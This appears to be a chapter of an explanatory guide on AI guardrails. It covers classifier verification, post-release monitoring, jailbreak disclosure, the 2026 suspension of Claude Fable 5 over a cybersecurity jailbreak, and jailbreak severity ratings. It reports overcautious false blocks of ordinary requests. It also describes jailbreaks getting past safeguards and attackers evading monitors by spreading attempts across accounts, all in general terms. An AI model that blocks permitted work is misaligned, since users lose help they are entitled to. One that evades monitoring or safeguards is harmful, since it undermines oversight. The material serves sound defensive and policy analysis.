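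*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit for agents that run programs. It defines a guardrail as sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For dangers that depend on what a program does when it runs, no algorithm can be both. Such an algorithm would correctly decide whether any given program is dangerous, and computer scientists have long known that no algorithm can answer such questions for every program. The paper also proves that no finite list of forbidden programs is sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

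Neither result rules out a sound guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs. For example, the mail assistant could run only ten scripts that its developer has examined. This would block every dangerous script, provided the developer examined the ten correctly, but it would also block nearly every useful script a user might ask for.

Real systems also have limits that the proofs leave out. A language model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and in principle someone could label each one. In practice there are far too many to label, a difficulty that better classifiers can reduce but not remove.

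Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof gives attackers no method for finding new attacks. The proof also doesn't show how long it would take to find a prompt that gets through, or how useful the answer would be. It would hold equally for a guardrail that a teenager can beat in a minute and for one that would take a skilled team ten years. Accordingly, Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparations to limit the damage, with the aim of making new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

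### A formal analysis of three classifiers

A narrower kind of proof applies to one classifier at a time. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, building them from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They then analysed whether each classifier would flag everything in a defined region of harmful content, including texts that nobody had tested.

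Proving this for every possible text is impractical, so the team examined only the last step of each classifier. Like a linear probe, this step turns a list of numbers that represents the text into a weighted total, and then into a score between 0 and 1. The team ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model and drew a box around the resulting lists, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is:

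> *z*_min = *b* + the sum, over every number *i*, of the smaller of *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight for number *i* and *b* is a constant. If the score at this worst point is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. The method is exact and takes very little computation.

Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. In the toxic examples, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. At the centre of the box the total is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, which gives a score of 88%. At the worst corner it is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which gives 12%, so the box fails the test if the threshold is 50%.

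Every box failed for all three classifiers, whether the team drew one large box or several smaller ones around clusters of similar texts. The Llama classifier failed even though it had correctly labelled 197 of 200 texts in an ordinary test.

However, a point in the box may not correspond to any text that a person could write, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert a failing point back into words. They therefore checked the toxic texts used to draw the boxes and found that some already scored far below the thresholds, between 0.002 and 0.070, so the classifiers do miss real toxic content. These misses also make the proof less informative, because a box that contains a misclassified text is certain to fail. For the single large box, running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same weakness.

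The team's second method replaced the boxes with a statistical model of where toxic texts tend to lie, then calculated what share of that distribution each classifier would flag. It used two thresholds, one that balanced false positives against false negatives and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. The last column of the table comes from the classifiers' published precision and recall.

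| Classifier | Threshold | Share of modelled toxic content flagged | Harmless test texts flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Balanced | 55% | 6 |
| BERT | Low | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-2 | Balanced | 90% | 25 |
| GPT-2 | Low | 98% | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same for both | 80% | 3 |

The setting that gave BERT its 100% also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The percentages also depend on how well the statistical model fits real toxic text. At its balanced threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic test texts but only 55% of the modelled content, so the fit may be poor. Even with a good fit, the percentages wouldn't guarantee protection against attackers, who look for texts that the classifier misses instead of choosing texts at random.

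The analysis covers only toxic language and only the final step of three classifiers that the researchers trained themselves. It doesn't apply directly to commercial systems such as Constitutional Classifiers, and it can't cover kinds of harm missing from the sample. A broader proof is difficult mainly because nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful text. Proofs are more practical for rules about actions, because software can compare an email address with a list of permitted recipients without judging what the message means.

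## Monitoring and repairing guardrails after release

After release, a developer can see what no test includes, such as how thousands of people use a product over several weeks and what attackers try after a refusal. The developer needs a way to find failures in the records of this use and a procedure for fixing them without causing new ones.

### What only live use reveals

A single flag is weak evidence against a user, because most flags are wrong when harm is rare, but repeated flags are stronger evidence. Suppose the mail assistant has 50,000 users who each have 20 exchanges a day, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. An ordinary user then gets a false flag about once in 100 days. If false flags fell on users at random, only about one of the 50,000 accounts would get five or more in a month.

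In practice, flags cluster in certain accounts. A microbiologist who asks 600 questions a month and triggers the classifier with 2% of them would collect about 12 flags, so a rule that suspended every account with five flags would mostly remove scientists. A reviewer has to read what the user asked and check whether the user kept rewording one refused request.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so that each account gets only one or two flags. The developer can connect these accounts by looking for shared payment cards, shared network addresses or nearly identical text. Such links suggest that the accounts belong to the same attacker but don't prove it, since a whole university may share one network address.

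Changes in the total number of flags are hard to interpret. If daily flags rise from 600 to 900 overnight, someone may have published a jailbreak, or a teacher may have assigned an essay on nerve gas. An update to the main model may also have made a probe that reads its activations less accurate. A fall can be more serious than a rise, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier produces no flags.

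Complaints are the quickest way to learn about false blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" moved the user to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Complaints don't show how common false blocks are, though, since many users rephrase the question or leave without complaining.

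Anthropic has added a cheap form of monitoring in which Claude reviews its own conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the company disclosed the system in October 2026, after running it since June. Right after a reply, Claude writes a short assessment that the user doesn't see. The assessment can include the type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. The system only marks conversations for later review and doesn't block anything.

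On Fable 5, the self-assessment caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The true catch rates could be lower, because the comparison leaves out conversations the expensive classifier missed. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss people who deliberately evade it. A disguised request that fooled the model when it answered might also fool it when it reviews the answer. At a 1% false positive rate, the mail assistant would produce far more flags than reviewers could read, so they would have to start with the highest priorities or with accounts that have several flags.

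### The privacy cost of keeping records

A developer that deletes each conversation after a day can't connect thirty innocent-looking questions asked over three weeks. For this reason, Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that the policy caused real problems with customers but let it study jailbreaks and reduce the damage they do.

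The mail assistant's records would be especially sensitive because they contain messages from people who never agreed to use the product. Its developer could keep the classifier scores for months but delete the text of unflagged exchanges within days. That would protect most users, but it would also make it harder to investigate a jailbreak that nobody noticed at the time. Limiting which employees can open flagged text, and recording each time they do, helps protect privacy without deleting evidence.

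Users may also face consequences outside the service. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, citing The Verge, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic gave a customer's chat messages to the police, and that she now faces a felony charge under Florida's law on written threats. Reporting a credible threat may protect someone, but people who know their messages can be reported may stop asking about violence or suicide, including those who want help. Developers should at least state plainly when staff read conversations and when they pass them on.

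### Reports from outside researchers

People outside the company report many of the most serious failures to the developer. A bug bounty pays people who report a flaw, and can attract testers whom the developer would never have hired. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that the existing programmes work badly. Both authors write from experience, as Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, but his organisation could also benefit if outsiders had a larger role.

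By one account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak in August 2026. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. A researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models couldn't be sure they were allowed to warn the other companies.

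Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which let a user complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

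Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could copy a published jailbreak before the developer repairs the fault. Software companies have long handled this with a time limit, where the researcher stays silent for a few months and then publishes. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes close to this. Anthropic does not pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic and tell other affected companies.

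Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would receive reports of weaknesses, grade them and warn every affected developer at once. Weaknesses differ greatly between companies, however. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, reports that the same attacks on four leading models produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

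### Access for verified users

Monitoring may show that one profession gets a large share of the false blocks. If 200 of the mail assistant's users are microbiologists, and each has 2% of their 20 daily exchanges falsely blocked, they account for 80 of the day's 500 false blocks. The developer could verify their profession and relax the classifier only for their accounts.

The argument is strongest for work such as penetration tests, which Anthropic says differ from real attacks only in who carries them out and with whose permission.

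The developer should confirm a person's identity and employer, ask what work the access is for, and relax only the checks that interfere with that work. A verified microbiologist could ask the mail assistant detailed questions about laboratory techniques, but Rule 1 would still forbid the assistant from giving a production method for a weapon. The developer also has to keep monitoring approved users, because they can misuse the access or lose control of their accounts. It should renew each approval regularly, since people change jobs.

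Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for cybersecurity and coding, when it launched in October 2026, according to Business Today.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a tester reports that the mail assistant gives weapons details when the request looks like historical research. The developer can work through the report in six steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on the same versions of the model, the classifier and the surrounding software. Repeat it many times to learn how often it works, and try variations to learn how far it extends.
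2. Judge how serious it is. This determines how quickly the developer must act and how many extra false blocks are acceptable in the meantime.
3. Write new examples. These should include harmless historical questions in the same style, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block historians. Set some aside for testing and never train on them.
4. Run the new version silently beside the old one on live traffic. Only the old version's decisions affect users.
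5. Compare both error rates, overall and by language, and rerun the tests from every earlier repair.
6. Release the new version to a small share of users first, keep the old one ready, and ask the tester to try again.

The first step also shows what needs repair. If the harmful exchange scored just below the threshold, moving the threshold might be enough. If it scored near zero, the classifier needs new training data. If the classifier flagged it correctly but the answer still reached the user, the fault is in the software, and retraining would not help.

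In the fourth step, reviewers mainly need to read the exchanges where the two versions disagree. The table gives invented results for one day.

| Flagged by | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 94 | 451 | 545 |
| Old version only | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| New version only | 4 | 346 | 350 |

Reviewing the 400 disagreements at three minutes each would take about 20 hours. The disagreements show that the new version catches three more harmful exchanges a day but blocks 297 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra catch. That could be worth it for weapons details, but the developer might first add more harmless examples and try again.

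A silent run, in which a new version of a guardrail checks live traffic while the old version still makes the decisions, can't reveal harmful exchanges that both versions miss. Reviewers should therefore also read a sample of unflagged traffic. The run also can't show how attackers will respond to the new version, because they see only the old one's decisions, so the developer needs a new round of red-teaming before the release.

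If a failure is too severe to wait for all six steps, the developer can lower the threshold or block a whole topic for a few days, accepting the false blocks until the proper repair is ready.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to make such a repair in the summer of 2026 while its most capable public model was offline. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient to release this kind of model publicly.

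On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says this was the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

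A report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards led to the suspension. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said it had seen the method used to find a few minor flaws that were already known. It said the government had given only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

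The government published much less. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. CNAS also mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

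One outsider who saw Amazon's findings supported Anthropic's view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that the findings concerned prompts designed to support defensive work and didn't involve mass exploitation of the model, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write code that demonstrates a flaw, which security teams often use to understand and repair the flaw.

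The evidence suggests that the reported results were not very dangerous, but it is less clear what else the method could have produced. Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models on the same flaws shows that they were easy to find, but an attacker would use the method to look for harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and no public test by anyone else confirms or refutes this. The Center for AI Safety argues in support of the government's concern that the model could present a foreseeable risk to national security if its safeguards were easy to bypass.

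A second dispute concerned universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found one after thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, UK AISI and others. Yet CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Both statements can be true, because a method can work throughout a long task and still cover too few kinds of request to count as universal. But UK AISI's speed suggests that testers might have found a universal jailbreak with more time, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one.

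In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports the institute's findings that safeguards are improving, but that testers could bypass every system they tried in some way. A separate public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 is harder to assess because, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic disputes that it was a real jailbreak.

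Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the government approved it for a set of American organisations, whose identities Anthropic already knew. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. The repair also caused more routine coding requests to be wrongly blocked.

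Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement.

Outside checks did not expand steadily after the episode. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 UK AISI did not get to test Anthropic's newest model before launch. At that stage, a developer can still change the safeguards without affecting users.

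### How Anthropic rates a jailbreak

During the dispute, there was no agreed way to rate how serious the bypass was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

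A jailbreak gets a score on each of four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: for how many different attack tasks does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but can raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

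Take an invented jailbreak that gets a coding assistant to find flaws in web software and write code to exploit them.

| Question | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up experts greatly, and no available tool matches it | Highest (4) |
| Breadth | Works on several kinds of flaw, but not on other attack tasks | Intermediate |
| Ease of weaponisation | Usually works at the first attempt, even for a novice user of AI | High |
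| Discoverability | Took a specialist months, and only a trusted tester knows it | 0 |

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. If the tester publishes the method, discoverability rises from zero to its maximum. If a free model can later find the same flaws, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have been serious, but today every scanner detects it.

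The draft is much less specific about responses and doesn't assign one to each level. Anthropic promises only to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. CNAS lists possible government responses, from fixing the single fault to requiring identity checks to shutting down all public access, and recommends stronger ones for higher risks. A developer who adopts the scale should write down in advance who acts at each level and how fast, because the lack of such a plan was the main problem in June.

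### Objections to the ratings

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the scale ignores where the model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot. The newsletter compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. US federal policy has since replaced them with a method that accounts for such facts. The mail assistant's developer would need to adjust the scale's ratings in a similar way, since a jailbreak that only produces text matters less than one that sends mail.

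Another problem is that developers may rate jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome a shared scale but point out that developers have a reason to understate these jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. This may be correct, but Anthropic, the company under criticism, chose and ran the comparison. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but still describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

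Jailbreaks are rated by how much help they give attackers beyond what is already available elsewhere, so if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model get lower ratings. The lower ratings describe the added risk accurately, but a well-protected model can then have a serious hole that nobody rates as urgent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since taken up the idea. It has released the first version of its own framework, Business Standard's *Explained* reported on 9 November 2026. The framework uses nearly the same four questions and scores each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It also says more clearly that a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers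 should handle such cases through their usual policies and security ratings.

The scale is less dependent on Anthropic because several companies back it, but all of them still have models to protect. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.
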